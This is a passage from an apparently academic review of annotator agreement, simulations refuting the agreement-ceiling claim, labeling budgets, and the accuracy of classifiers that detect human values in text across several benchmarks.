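A change of population moves the ceiling as well. Suppose 80% of annotators in one country see humility in a text, but only 30% in another do. The best answer is yes in the first country, where it matches 80% of the labels, and no in the second, where it matches 70%. If researchers pool equal numbers of annotators from both, 55% of the labels are yes, so no single answer can match more than 55%. A model that knew each annotator's country could give the best answer for each and match 75%. Inoshita therefore ties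 every ceiling to a particular population of annotators, a set of guidelines, a list of labels and the information the model receives.

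## Simulations and counterexamples to the agreement ceiling

A few lines of algebra show that annotators' agreement does not cap a model's score, but researchers kept claiming that it does. In *Inter-Annotator Agreement and the Upper Limit on Machine Performance*, Boguslav and Cohen (2017) searched the literature for the source of this claim and had a professional search service do the same. Neither search found a study that established the limit, and none of the papers that asserted it cited one.

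The six collected statements of the agreement ceiling don't all mean the same thing. One paper calls average agreement an upper bound on "the accuracy of any classifier". Resnik and Lin call it a limit on "our ability to measure automated performance", which is a claim about tests rather than systems. Their version is partly right, because noisy test labels make small improvements hard to detect.

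Boguslav and Cohen also asked a search service for counterexamples. It screened about 100 papers and kept six, which together reported 20 systems that scored above the annotators' agreement. The median score of these systems was 0.84, against a median agreement of 0.75. Other systems in the collection scored below the agreement, with a median of 0.59, although the agreement on their tasks was almost the same (0.76). Because the search was for systems that beat agreement, its results can't be used to estimate how often systems do so.

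Some of the 20 are better counterexamples than others. Most compare an agreement score, often kappa, with a system's F1. Boguslav and Cohen defend this comparison for tasks such as marking the names of drugs in a clinical note, where chance agreement is close to zero and kappa equals F1. It doesn't work for yes-or-no labels. In the earlier example of a common value, two annotators had a kappa of 0.80 and an F1 of 0.90, so a system with an F1 of 0.85 would seem to beat them even though it did worse.

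One of the six papers is about detecting lies in recordings of real trials, where the annotators' kappas were between 0.01 and 0.20. People are barely better than chance at spotting lies, and whether someone lied doesn't depend on what annotators think, so their agreement was never a plausible limit on a system's accuracy. A competition on extracting timelines from Mayo Clinic notes is a more convincing counterexample. An adjudicator settled the final labels, and a few systems beat even the agreement between the annotators and the adjudicator.

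The paper had little effect at first. Richie and colleagues found that it had seven citations by March 2022 and that the ceiling claim was still appearing in journals and university lecture slides. A year before the paper came out, Mozetič, Grčar and Smailović had made a version of the claim their main hypothesis in *Multilingual Twitter Sentiment Classification* (2016). Their classifiers came close to the level of agreement on three datasets and stayed below it on three others, which a reader who already expected a ceiling could take as evidence of one.

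The belief in an agreement ceiling probably cost money too. In 2015 Hill, Reichart and Korhonen collected a new set of word-similarity ratings, SimLex-999, partly because systems had already reached the level of agreement between annotators on older sets. Richie and colleagues point out that the older sets may still have been useful.

### Two simulated annotators

Richie and colleagues thought that the field needed a demonstration stripped of the peculiarities of real datasets. In their first experiment, each text is a single number $x$, drawn from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. It could stand for how humble the wording is. An annotator marks the text with probability

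$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}},$$

which is 50% at $x$ = 0, 73% at $x$ = 1 and 88% at $x$ = 2. Two annotators follow this rule, each with their own luck.

Both annotators label the same 100 test texts. They split 1,000 training texts between them, so each training text has one label. A logistic regression, a method that fits this kind of S-shaped curve, learns from the 1,000 labels and predicts the more likely label for each test text. The averages over 100 repetitions were as follows.

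| | F1 | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Between the two annotators | 0.58 | 0.16 |
| Between the model and an annotator | 0.67 | about 0.35 |

The model did about as well as any model could. Applied to this curve, the formulas for yes-or-no labels give an expected agreement of 58.7% between two annotators (kappa 0.17) and 67.5% between an annotator and a model that always picks the likelier label (kappa 0.35). A thousand labels were enough for the model to do this well, even though two annotators would have disagreed on about 41% of the texts.

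The model still tended to agree more with the annotators in repetitions where they agreed more with each other ($r$ = 0.48). An annotator who happens to give the likelier answer to most of the test texts will agree more both with the model, which always gives that answer, and with the other annotator, who usually does. Richie and colleagues suspect that this correlation is part of the ceiling claim's appeal, and that some writers who say "ceiling" only mean that low agreement is a bad sign.

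The 0.48 comes from chance in drawing and labelling the texts, since the task stayed the same between repetitions. It therefore can't show that tasks with higher agreement are easier to learn. Better evidence for that is the correlation of 0.51 that Boguslav and Cohen found across all the systems they collected. They also report 0.81 among the 20 winners, but part of that is an artefact of picking cases where the second number exceeds the first. If one draws pairs of random numbers between 0 and 1 and sorts each pair, the smaller and larger numbers correlate at 0.5. The modest conclusion is that agreement is "an indication of how hard a recognition task is", as Roberts and colleagues write in a passage that *SemClinBr* (2022) quotes when describing a set of Portuguese clinical notes.

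### When the simulated model loses

The second experiment makes the annotators and the model more realistic. The probability that an annotator marks a text becomes

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\gamma(x_1 + m x_2 + b)}},$$

and Richie and colleagues vary four things.

| Dial | Settings | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in thresholds, $b$ | 0, 0.25, 0.5 | One annotator has $+b$ and marks more texts; the other has $-b$ and marks fewer |
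| Steadiness, $\gamma$ | 1, 3, 6 | At $x_1$ = 1, with the other dials at 0, an annotator says yes 73%, 95% or 99.8% of the time |
| Weight of a hidden variable, $m$ | 0, 0.25, 0.5 | Annotators respond to a second feature, $x_2$, which the model never receives |
| Random model outputs | Off, on | The model draws its answer by chance, as an annotator does, instead of giving the likelier one |

That makes 54 combinations, each repeated 400 times. The model's average F1 was higher than the annotators' in 46 of them. One of these 46 is a combination that Richie and colleagues consider realistic, with steady annotators ($\gamma$ = 6, for a kappa of 0.61), slightly different thresholds and a mildly important hidden variable.

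The model's lead increased when the annotators had different thresholds. In an extreme case, one perfectly consistent annotator marks every text above −0.5 and another marks every text above 0.5, so they disagree on the 38% of texts in between. A model trained on both learns a threshold near 0 and disagrees with each annotator on only half of those texts, or 19% of all texts. The model comes out ahead because its score is averaged over the two annotators, which favors a compromise threshold that neither of them uses.

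The model lost in eight combinations, all with a hidden variable:

| Weight of hidden variable | Model outputs | Threshold difference | Steadiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | Random | 0 or 0.25 | 1 |
| 0.5 | Random | 0 | 1, 3 or 6 |
| 0.5 | Random | 0.25 or 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.5 | Likelier answer | 0 | 6 |

Random outputs remove the model's main advantage, and few people would build a classifier that way. The last row is more worrying because the annotators there agree with each other for a reason the model has no access to. They are steady, share a threshold and both see the hidden variable. If they were perfectly steady, they would agree on every text, while a model that saw only $x_1$ would mislabel about 15% of them.

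The simulation is a mild test even at its highest setting, where the hidden variable accounts for only a fifth of the variance in what the annotators respond to and the logistic regression has nearly the right form for the rest. A classifier that looks for values in posts may lack much more of the information that annotators use. Readers of the post about invisible disabilities, for example, might know who wrote it, what it was replying to and how such slogans are normally used. Two readers who share this background can agree with each other more than either agrees with a model trained on the sentence alone.

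The simulations therefore refute the ceiling as a general law, but they give no reason to expect that a particular value classifier will exceed it. Richie and colleagues accepted that most past models were badly misspecified, but expected larger datasets and neural networks to change this.

### Noise in the test labels and noise in the training labels

If annotators disagree because some of them make mistakes, even a perfect model loses points to random errors in the test labels. Random errors in the training labels do less harm because they aren't consistently biased one way and largely cancel out over many texts, as they did in the first simulation. However, the model needs more labels to learn the same thing.

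Reidsma and Carletta (2008), in *Reliability Measurement without Limits*, used simulated data to test a rule of thumb in computational linguistics that a kappa of 0.8 guarantees usable data and 0.67 is tolerable. They generated 3,000 items, each with one feature and one of five true labels, and corrupted the labels to imitate a human coder. They trained a neural network on 2,000 of the items with their corrupted labels and scored it on the other 1,000 twice, once against the corrupted labels, as a real project would have to, and once against the true ones.

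When the coder's errors were random, the network was more accurate than its test score indicated. It didn't learn the errors in the training labels, but similar errors in the test labels made some of its correct answers count as wrong. When the coder instead overused one label, the network's score could exceed its true accuracy, because it learned to overuse that label too and the test labels had the same bias.

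The weaker the relationship between the feature and the true label, the higher the kappa at which the inflation began. With a very strong relationship, it began once kappa fell to about 0.55. With a moderate or strong one, it began within the range that researchers commonly tolerate, and with a weak one it could begin above 0.8.

Reidsma and Carletta recommend looking for patterns in the disagreements. One of their checks is to test whether two coders' labels are associated, using only the items on which they disagree. This doesn't work for yes-or-no labels, because two coders who disagree always give opposite answers. A simpler check, which they credit to Wiebe, Bruce and O'Hara, is to compare how often each coder uses each label. Neither check would detect a habit that all the annotators shared, such as the students' tendency to underrate religious language in the earlier example.

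Errors can also be random but concentrated in certain kinds of text. In *From Annotator Agreement to Noise Models*, Beigman Klebanov and Beigman (2009) divide items into easy ones, on which all annotators agree, and hard ones, on which each annotator chooses a label at random. Hard items probably resemble one another, so a model trained on them may learn a rule from the random labels and misapply it to easy items. They call this hard case bias. It shrinks with some learning methods as the dataset grows, but they showed that it can persist with the voted perceptron, a popular algorithm at the time, however much data there is.

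The same division can show how much noise is left in a test file. Suppose two annotators agree on 900 of 1,000 items, for a kappa of 0.8. At 95% confidence, up to 125 of those agreements could be coin flips that happened to match. Two equally good systems could then differ by up to 35 correct answers, or 3.9%, by chance. This bound is cautious, and the normal approximation that Beigman Klebanov and Beigman allow for large samples lowers it to about 16 answers. Five annotators who are unanimous on 660 of 1,000 items have a lower kappa, around 0.64, but at most 5% of their unanimous labels are coin flips.

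Beigman Klebanov and Beigman would test only on items that annotators agree on, because they think the hard ones have no settled answer. This is reasonable for grammar or metaphor but suits values less well, since it would drop humility in the disability post from the test and leave mostly texts that a model was unlikely to get wrong.

Foley (2018), in *Explainable Agreement through Simulation for Tasks with Subjective Labels*, used simulation to estimate when a test set can no longer reliably measure improvement. The test set contained 343 web pages that annotators had rated for controversy. Foley simulated systems that behave like a single human annotator and scored them by AUC, the chance that a controversial page ranks above an uncontroversial one. Under the most favourable assumptions, 90% of the simulated scores fell between 0.86 and 0.92. The best published system had scored 0.856,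 and Foley concluded that nobody should believe further gains without more labels.

The worry about a small, heavily used test set is sound. But a simulated annotator shows only the ceiling for a model that answers like an individual annotator, and a model that had learned the average opinion could really do better.

### More texts or more annotators per text

A project with money for 3,000 labels can have three people label each of 1,000 texts or one person label each of 3,000. Most projects collect several labels per text. Dorner and Hardt (2024) proved in *Don't Label Twice* that, with a large enough budget, collecting one label per text is better for finding out which of two yes-or-no classifiers is more accurate.

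Suppose each label is right 80% of the time. The wrong labels then shrink the expected gap between the two classifiers to 60% of its true size. A majority vote of three is right 89.6% of the time and shrinks the gap only to 79%, so the expected gap is 1.32 times as large as with single labels. But labeling three times as many texts once each cuts the random variation in the measured gap by a factor of roughly $\sqrt{3}$ = 1.73, which makes the gap easier to detect than voting does.

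Dorner and Hardt checked smaller budgets numerically across more than four billion combinations of settings and found no exception. The result can fail if unlabelled texts are expensive or if the label errors favour the worse classifier. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) reports the same pattern with real raters. One rating per document gave more stable rankings of systems than two ratings on half as many documents.

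In the theorem, the correct label is the one most annotators would give. The advice reverses if the target is instead the spread of opinion. Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024), in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, simulated ratings of toxic and offensive comments and compared an ideal model with a slightly worse one. When they measured each model's distance from the average human rating, telling the two apart with 1,000 items required at least 25 raters per item.

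Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2026), in *Forest vs Tree*, found that 1,000 ratings in total could be enough on every dataset they tried, given a suitable metric. This almost always required more than ten raters per item, and therefore fewer than 100 items. Korn and Welty (2026), in *Building better AI benchmarks*, summarize the group's advice, which is to collect more items to measure accuracy against the majority vote and use more raters per item to measure the range of opinion. The usual three annotators per text are a poor compromise because they are more than accuracy requires but too few to capture the range of opinion.

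These budgets are too low if the same people label many texts, because one unusual annotator then affects all of those texts. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026) accounts for this in a collection of social media comments that raters had labelled in batches of 20. The number of ratings needed to detect a difference in accuracy rose from 500 to 2,500. The worse model in that test had 30% of its answers scrambled, so subtler differences would take more ratings. Value datasets are probably more exposed to this problem, given that 23 people labelled the whole Moral Foundations Twitter Corpus.

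Individual labels can be unreliable even when the ranking of models is stable. *Whose Gold?* (2026) found that six models could keep the same order across different pools of annotators, partly because the models were far apart, while the labels of single items changed a good deal. Training a value detector on those labels, or looking up what people thought of a particular text, requires accurate labels for individual items. Two of the four datasets examined could not be used for the analysis because their makers had discarded the record of who gave which label.

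## Classifiers trained on texts labelled for values

In the simulations, a thousand labels were enough for a model to agree with the annotators more than they agreed with each other. Classifiers trained on real texts have done less well, and researchers often blame low agreement among annotators. The experiments provide at least as strong evidence for other causes, above all that most values occur rarely.

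### Testimony on net neutrality

Kenneth Fleischmann, Douglas Oard, Emi Ishita and colleagues have been working on automatic value labelling since 2009. One of their early corpora contains all 102 testimonies prepared for US Senate, House and Federal Communications Commission hearings on net neutrality, the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic alike. One coder labelled every sentence for freedom, honor, innovation, justice, social order and wealth, and a second coder labelled 20 of the testimonies. The two reached substantial agreement on four of the values, but only moderate agreement on honor and justice.

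The group first trained support vector machines, a standard method before neural networks. *Thematic Analysis of Words that Invoke Values in the Net Neutrality Debate* (Fleischmann, Takayama and colleagues, 2015) reports an F1 of 0.71 on unseen testimonies. The classifiers agreed with a human coder nearly as often as another human would on every value except honor. Low agreement between human coders can't fully explain this exception, because their agreement on justice was also only moderate. The coders marked honor least often, so the classifiers had the fewest examples of it to learn from.

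The 2015 paper adds a much cruder system, a "values dictionary" that attaches values to single words or pairs of words and ignores the rest of the sentence. If the dictionary lists "financial" under wealth, every sentence containing that word gets the wealth label. This system also scored 0.71. Some entries under freedom make obvious sense, such as "unfettered", "gatekeeper" and "censorship", but the researchers could see no theme in 38 of the 70 words listed there, including "edit" and "greatly". Such words may work well enough in testimony about net neutrality but would probably be useless elsewhere.

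### Single labels or discussed labels

The group later turned to editorials about nuclear power in the *Mainichi Shimbun*, a Japanese newspaper, from the years after the 2011 Fukushima accident. In *Cost-Effective Learning for Classifying Human Values*, Ishita, Fukuda and colleagues describe how two annotators labelled 120 editorials for eight values, in six rounds of 20. After each round the annotators discussed their differences, settled on a final label for every sentence and revised the guidelines.

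The experiment compared two ways of using a fixed number of annotations. A discussed label takes two annotations, so 1,000 annotations yield either 500 sentences with discussed labels or 1,000 sentences with one label each. Ishita and colleagues trained support vector machines both ways on growing amounts of text from rounds 2 to 5, then scored them against discussed labels for the 540 sentences of round 6. In the table, a plus in the last column means that discussed labels gave better results for the same number of annotations, averaged over the whole learning curve.

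| Value | Mean kappa | Marked after discussion | Rise due to discussion | Effect of discussion on F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wealth | 0.61 | 13% | 2 points | −0.09 |
| Safety | 0.57 | 33% | 4 points | −0.01 |
| Social order | 0.43 | 72% | 5 points | +0.02 |
| Intention (feelings, sincerity, principle) | 0.42 | 9% | 2 points | −0.03 |
| Human welfare (benefits to the public) | 0.40 | 10% | 1 point | −0.05 |
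| Consequence (judging by results) | 0.16 | 44% | 11 points | +0.09 |

The other two values, freedom and personal welfare, were too rare for the experiment. Kappa for freedom was 0 in four rounds and 1 in another, but these scores reflect the small number of examples more than how well the annotators agreed.

Discussion helped most for consequence because the annotators had missed so many sentences that expressed it. One marked 35% of the training sentences and the other 31%, but after discussion they marked 44%. Each had evidently passed over sentences that they accepted once the other pointed them out. A classifier trained on the single labels would learn to mark too few sentences. But the test labels were also settled through discussion, so part of the 0.09 probably comes from training and testing on labels made in the same way.

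Wealth is the opposite case. One annotator called it relatively easy to label because particular words signal it. Discussion hardly changed the labels, whereas an extra sentence might contain a word for money that was new to the classifier. Kappa alone is a poor guide to which values need discussion. Social order and human welfare had almost the same kappa, yet discussion helped one and hurt the other. The increase in the number of marked sentences matches the results more closely.

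For safety and human welfare, single labels did better at small budgets, but discussed labels overtook them as the budget grew. Ishita and colleagues did not count the time spent on discussion, so discussion is somewhat less efficient than these figures suggest.

### The shared benchmarks

Touché's 2023 competition, ValueEval, gave researchers a shared test set labelled with twenty categories based on Schwartz's values. The best run reached an official macro-F1 of 0.56. The organisers' standard BERT model scored 0.42, and a baseline that assigned every category to every argument scored 0.26. The official score averages precision and recall over the categories before combining them. Averaging the twenty F1 scores instead would put the runner-up first, with 0.55 to the official winner's 0.54.

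The 2024 competition replaced arguments with sentences from news articles and party manifestos. The sentences come from a corpus presented in *ValuesML* (Scharfbillig, Reitis-Münstermann and colleagues, 2026). According to *Measuring Human Values in Text With Classifiers* (Yeste and Rosso, 2026), a separate team for each of nine languages marked the passages that express a value, and curators then reviewed the labels and kept only the dominant values of each sentence. The top run in 2024 scored 0.39 on the original languages, and the best runs on an English machine translation scored 0.28.

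Víctor Yeste and Paolo Rosso have published a series of experiments on the English version. Their highest overall score, 0.34, came from averaging three models and choosing the decision threshold on validation data. This is below the 0.39 from 2024, although a system that uses the original texts has an advantage over one that uses translations.

Milkova and Rudnev (2026), in *Detecting Basic Values in A Noisy Russian Social Media Text Data*, trained a Russian-language classifier on posts from the social network VKontakte. The language model GPT-4 labelled the training posts, and three human experts labelled 1,000 other posts as a check.

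| Corpus | Texts and values | Annotators | Agreement | Best scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Net neutrality | 8,660 sentences, 6 values | 1, with a second for 20 of 102 testimonies | Moderate to substantial | F1 0.71, over 5 values |
| Nuclear editorials | 3,312 sentences, 8 values | 2 | Kappa 0.09 to 0.61 | Published as learning curves |
| ValueEval 2023 | 8,865 arguments, 20 categories | Judged 54 narrower values, later merged | Alpha 0.49 | Macro-F1 0.56 (2023) |
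| ValuesML | 74,231 sentences, 19 values | 66, in nine teams | Alpha 0.49; 0.34 to 0.68 by language | Macro-F1 0.39 in original languages, 0.28 in English (2024); 0.34 in English (2026) |
| VKontakte | 24,000 posts, 10 values | GPT-4; 3 experts on 1,000 other posts | Kappa 0.60 among experts | F1 0.71 against GPT-4, 0.53 against experts (2026) |

Milkova and Rudnev also report an "F1-macro" of 0.83. This averages the score for detecting a value with the score for detecting its absence, which is much easier, so it can't be compared with the macro-F1 scores in the table.

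### Testing the explanation from low agreement

Fang, Fang and Nguyen (2023), who had entered the competition, suggested in *Epicurus at SemEval-2023 Task 4* that low agreement could be why even the best ValueEval system scored only about 0.55. The dataset's published alpha of 0.49 measured agreement on the 54 narrower values that annotators had judged, such as "be humble" and "have wealth". To measure agreement on the 20 broader categories, two members of the team relabelled 100 arguments and got an alpha of just 0.31. The team blamed the scheme for having too many values, some of which overlap. For example, having wealth counts towards power, while having no debts counts towards personal security.

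Alpha and F1 are on different scales, but there is a simple conversion. If two annotators each mark a share $p$ of the texts, the F1 between them is

$$F_1 = p + \kappa(1 - p).$$

In the earlier example of humility in 100 sentences, $p$ = 0.1 and kappa = 0.44 give the F1 of 0.50. Alpha is close enough to kappa to use in its place. The ValueEval scores for assigning every category to every argument imply that the average category applies to about 15% of arguments. At that rate, an alpha of 0.49 in every category would give an F1 of about 0.57 between two annotators, and an alpha of 0.31 would give about 0.41.

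The best system's score of 0.55 is therefore about as good as a second annotator's when compared with the alpha of 0.49, and much better when compared with the alpha of 0.31. Neither alpha is ideal for this comparison, because the 0.49 is for other categories and the 0.31 comes from two new annotators and a small sample. Hedonism, for example, applies to 3.4% of the arguments, so 100 arguments should contain about three cases.

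Low agreement very probably lowered the systems' scores, because errors in the test labels cause some correct answers to be marked wrong, but 0.55 was not necessarily near the maximum. Combining the best run for each category would have scored 0.59 on the same labels, although choosing the runs after seeing the test scores inflates that number. The team's own system is also evidence that there was room to improve. It compared each argument with written definitions of the values and scored 0.19 on humility and 0.22 on stimulation, while the organisers' BERT model scored 0.07 and 0.05 with the same labels.

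ValuesML provides a sharper test. Its alpha, measured before curation, is practically the same as ValueEval's, so annotator agreement can't explain why the best scores are roughly 30% lower in the original languages and 40% lower in English. If the alpha held for every value, the F1 between two annotators would be about 0.50. The best system reaches 0.39 in the original languages and 0.34 in English. Since these systems still score below what a second annotator would, their weaknesses are mostly due to the systems themselves rather than to annotator disagreement.

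### Rare values and F1

Values are less frequent in ValuesML than in ValueEval. An argument in ValueEval is labelled with about three value categories on average, while a sentence in ValuesML has an average of 0.58 values, and half of the sentences have none. The average value applies to 3% of sentences in ValuesML, compared with 15% of arguments in ValueEval.

F1 depends heavily on how common a value is in the text. Suppose a classifier finds 60% of the sentences that express a value and wrongly marks 10% of those that don't. If half of the sentences express the value, its F1 is 0.71. If only 2% do, wrong marks outnumber right ones by about eight to one and F1 falls to 0.18, although the classifier distinguishes the two kinds of sentence equally well.

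Mishra and Morren (2024), in *Eric Fromm at Touché*, tuned their prompts for language models on part of the validation file, balanced so that roughly half the sentences expressed the value in question. GPT-3.5 scored 0.63 on that part but 0.23 on the test file. They thought the most likely reason was that the two files had very different distributions of values and words.

Within each benchmark, too, common values tend to get higher scores. The rank correlation between a value's frequency and its F1 is about 0.67 for the winning ValueEval run. It is about 0.58 for the best results that Yeste and Rosso (2026), in *More Context, Larger Models, or Moral Knowledge?*, obtained on ValuesML. Some of this is built into F1, but the exceptions are large:

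| Value | Share of arguments (ValueEval) | F1 of winning run | Share of sentences (ValuesML) | Best F1 in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universalism: nature | 9% | 0.84 | 2.0% | 0.59 |
| Tradition | 10% | 0.65 | 1.3% | 0.46 |
| Security: societal | 25% | 0.67 | 7.9% | 0.45 |
| Universalism: concern | 37% | 0.74 | 5.0% | 0.43 |
| Self-direction: action | 25% | 0.71 | 3.5% | 0.21 |
| Humility | 5% | 0.19 | 0.2% | 0.18 |
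| Self-direction: thought | 9% | 0.59 | 1.2% | 0.16 |
| Conformity: interpersonal | 4% | 0.61 | 1.3% | 0.13 |

The right-hand column is slightly generous, because it takes the best of many set-ups on the test file for each value.

Nature is the easiest value to detect in both benchmarks, although it is far from common. This is probably because it has distinctive vocabulary, such as "wetlands" and "pollution", just as words for money made wealth easy to detect in the Japanese editorials. Sentences about someone's freedom to decide for themselves can concern schools, taxes or medicine, so they share few words. In ValuesML, action self-direction occurs more than twice as often as tradition, but its score is less than half of tradition's.

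ValuesML has too little data on humility, with only 30 test sentences and roughly 100 for training, so even the 0.18 is a rough estimate. More examples would surely help. But thought self-direction and interpersonal conformity score no higher, despite having about six times as many test sentences. For these two, Yeste and Rosso point to the fine distinctions they require, such as between forming one's own ideas and choosing one's own actions.

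### Agreement and F1 value by value

Few projects publish both agreement and classifier scores for each value. The VKontakte study is one of them, and for five of its ten values Milkova and Rudnev discuss the two together:

| Value | Kappa among experts | Classifier's F1 against experts | Classifier's F1 against GPT-4 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benevolence | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| Achievement | 0.54 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
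| Power | 0.39 | 0.21 | 0.64 |
| Stimulation | 0.38 | 0.34 | 0.73 |
| Conformity | 0.27 | 0.24 | 0.52 |

The classifier matched the experts best on the values that the experts agreed on most. Milkova and Rudnev conclude that the ambiguity of some values may explain both kinds of disagreement. That is plausible, but rarity would produce the same pattern, because it lowers both kappa and F1. The Moral Foundations Twitter Corpus has the same problem, since its rarest foundations also have the lowest agreement.

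The right-hand column suggests a further cause. The classifier learned GPT-4's idea of power and stimulation fairly well, but lost points because the experts understood these values differently. For example, the experts took a wish to be healthy as a concern for security, while GPT-4 tended to read it as self-improvement. Overall F1 drops from 0.71 to 0.53 when the same classifier is scored on similar posts against the experts' majority instead of GPT-4's labels.

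GPT-4 labelled each post five times, so the classifier's scores can be compared with GPT-4's consistency. Across the ten values, the rank correlation between the two is only about 0.16. The rank correlation between the classifier's scores and the share of posts it marks for each value is about 0.60. Ten values are too few for precise figures, but the results fit the benchmarks, where frequency mattered a good deal. Self-direction was one of the values on which GPT-4 was least consistent, but the classifier scored 0.77 on it, perhaps because it found self-direction in 43% of the posts.

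### Context, definitions and larger models

A system that sees one sentence at a time may lack the information it needs. In *More Context, Larger Models, or Moral Knowledge?*, Yeste and Rosso tested this by varying one factor at a time. They trained two sizes of DeBERTa, a successor to BERT, on the target sentence alone, on the sentence with up to two neighbours on each side, or on as much of the document as would fit in the input.

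Giving the models the whole document raised macro-F1 from 0.260 to 0.285 for the smaller model and from 0.242 to 0.280 for the larger one. Adding only two neighbouring sentences on each side helped the smaller model but lowered the larger one's score to 0.207. The whole document produced the largest gains on hedonism (0.10), face and tradition (0.09 each). A sentence may express one of these values without indicating why the event it describes matters to anyone.

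Adding short definitions and annotation guidelines to the input raised the scores by another 0.01 to 0.03. The best single model in the study, the smaller DeBERTa given both the document and the definitions, reached 0.314. In a control experiment, Yeste and Rosso replaced the definitions most relevant to each sentence with randomly chosen ones, and the model still scored 0.311. The model apparently benefited from seeing the values defined during training but gained little from having the definitions matched to the sentence.

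The gains are small because the added text corrects some labels but introduces errors in others, as two sentences from one document show. In the first, a minister argues that maintaining living standards requires immigration. Given only the sentence, the model labelled it as care for the members of one's group. With the document and a passage about societal security, it correctly changed the label to societal security. In the second sentence, a commissioner concedes that irregular arrivals need better handling. The model had correctly labelled it as conformity to rules, but wrongly added societal security when given the additional text. Of the sentences whose labels changed when the model received the whole document, 25% became exactly right and 18% stopped being right.

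Missing context therefore lowers scores, but on this evidence by only 0.03 or 0.04 macro-F1. Model size matters even less, since the larger DeBERTa did no better than the smaller one. Large language models given only the definitions, with no training on the labels, did worse than both DeBERTa models.

### Change of domain

Scores fall more when the kind of text changes. The ValueEval organisers also tested the systems on the *Nahj al-Balagha*, a collection of Islamic religious texts, and on *New York Times* articles about the coronavirus. The winning system's score fell from 0.56 on the main test to 0.40 on the religious texts and 0.27 on the newspaper articles. The highest score by any system was 0.40 on the religious texts and 0.34 on the articles.

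The scores fall partly because the average category is rarer in the two extra test files. Assigning every category to every argument scores 0.26 on the main test file but only 0.13 and 0.15 on the other two. The extra files are also small. The religious one has 279 arguments, and some categories have so few examples in it that one correct answer can change the score a lot. On the newspaper articles, three teams scored 1.00 on interpersonal conformity while the overall winner scored 0.

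Even with these reservations, a drop of 0.16 or more is several times the gain from adding the document or the definitions on ValuesML. The likely reason is that a classifier can score well by relying on words that accompany a value in one debate but don't indicate it when the subject changes. The dictionary for net neutrality is an extreme example. For measuring the values of a whole society, whose texts cover every subject, this is a more serious limit than the agreement score of any one dataset.

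### Using the circle of values

Most classifiers decide on each value separately and ignore Schwartz's circle. Yeste and Rosso tried to exploit it in two ways.

*Do Schwartz Higher-Order Values Help Sentence-Level Human Value Detection?* (2026) tests a model that first chooses among broad groups of values, such as openness to change, and then considers only the values in the chosen groups. This didn't reliably help. If the first step rejects a value's group, the second step can't recover that value. Adjusting the decision thresholds and averaging a few models improved results more reliably, with little extra computation.

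In a second, gentler attempt, described in *Beyond Independent Labels* (2026), Yeste and Rosso placed the 19 values at equal distances around a circle and penalised the model during training for putting probability on values far from the correct one. Macro-F1 rose from 0.293 to 0.296, but a circle with the values in random order did about as well (0.295).

They then changed only the final step, without retraining the model. The system now chose the combination of labels with the highest total score, instead of deciding yes or no for each value separately. The score combined the model's confidence with a small bonus for neighbouring values and a small penalty for opposite ones. This changed the labels of about 2% of sentences. For example, it removed two mistaken labels from a sentence about power over others: dependability and universal concern, which are on the opposite side of the circle.

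The resulting combinations fitted the theory slightly better, but only when the circle had the true order. Macro-F1 stayed at 0.294, partly because Yeste and Rosso accepted only settings that preserved it. The circle can make the output more consistent with the theory, but it gave the model little help in labelling sentences correctly. More consistent output isn't always better, because a sentence on school prayer can appeal to both tradition and self-direction.

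### How thresholds change comparisons between groups

Social scientists usually want to know how often a value appears in a body of text, and whether one party or newspaper appeals to it more than another. They seldom care about the label of a single sentence. In *Measuring Human Values in Text With Classifiers*, Yeste and Rosso checked whether a classifier with a respectable macro-F1 measures these frequencies and differences correctly.

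A classifier gives each sentence a probability for each value, and a threshold turns the probability into a label. The main system found 39% fewer values than the annotators with the usual threshold of 0.5, and 28% more with the threshold that gave the best macro-F1 on validation data. F1 favours this over-labelling because it doesn't count the sentences that a system correctly leaves unlabelled. For a classifier with accurate probabilities, the threshold that maximises F1 is half of the highest F1 it can reach. Here that would be about 0.17, so the classifier would label many sentences that probably don't express the value.

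Yeste and Rosso also set a threshold for each value so that, on the validation file, the system marked it as often as the annotators had. The system's total was then within 1% of the annotators', and macro-F1 changed by no more than 0.001. Two versions of a classifier can get nearly the same benchmark score even when one marks values over 25% more often than the annotators did.

A classifier can get the overall total right and still misstate the difference between groups of texts. Suppose a value appears in 14% of manifesto sentences and 6% of news sentences, and a classifier finds half of the real cases and wrongly marks 5% of the other sentences. It then marks 11.3% of manifesto sentences (7% correctly and 4.3% wrongly) and 7.7% of news sentences (3% correctly and 4.7% wrongly). The true gap is 8 points, but the measured gap is 3.6. If the classifier's error rates are the same in both groups,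 the measured gap equals the true gap multiplied by the difference between the share of real cases it finds and the share of other sentences it wrongly marks, here 0.50 − 0.05 = 0.45.

The classifier understated differences between the nine source languages by about 40%, even with the thresholds that gave the right total. Differences between manifestos and news kept their size only because a second error happened to offset the shrinkage. The classifier wrongly found universal concern in 8.1% of the manifesto sentences without it, compared with 2.8% of such news sentences. With the threshold tuned for macro-F1, some gaps grew too large. Manifestos appeal to stimulation 4.8 percentage points more often than news does, but the classifier measured a gap of 8.5 points.

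Textbook corrections for a classifier's error rates, which assume the same rates in every group, made this worse. They inflated the differences between manifestos and news by a factor of 2.6 to 3.9. In the most accurate method, Yeste and Rosso averaged the classifier's probabilities over a group and added its average error on some annotated documents from that group. With about 58 annotated documents per language, this method detected 86% of the clear differences between languages, while simple counting detected 49%. With about 22 per language, it detected 60%, compared with 51% for simple counting.

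A separate team annotated each language, and the teams had very different labelling habits. The French and English teams found a value in 30% of sentences, and the Hebrew team found one in 86%. A correction based on each team's labels reproduces those habits along with any real differences between the texts. Annotators from different teams would have to label the same texts to separate the two.

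## Large language models compared with human coders

The classifiers described so far learned from thousands of labelled sentences, and so picked up the labellers' habits. A large language model can label texts without seeing any of a project's labelled examples, because it has already learned from ordinary writing how people talk about fairness, safety or tradition. In this zero-shot labelling, researchers prompt the model with the codebook and a text, and ask which labels apply.

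To evaluate models' labels, researchers usually have several people and several models label the same texts with the same codebook, then compare model-human agreement with human-human agreement. This design tests whether models can recognize values in text, not whether they act on those values. It treats human-human agreement as a point of comparison that models can exceed.

### Fourteen political science studies coded again

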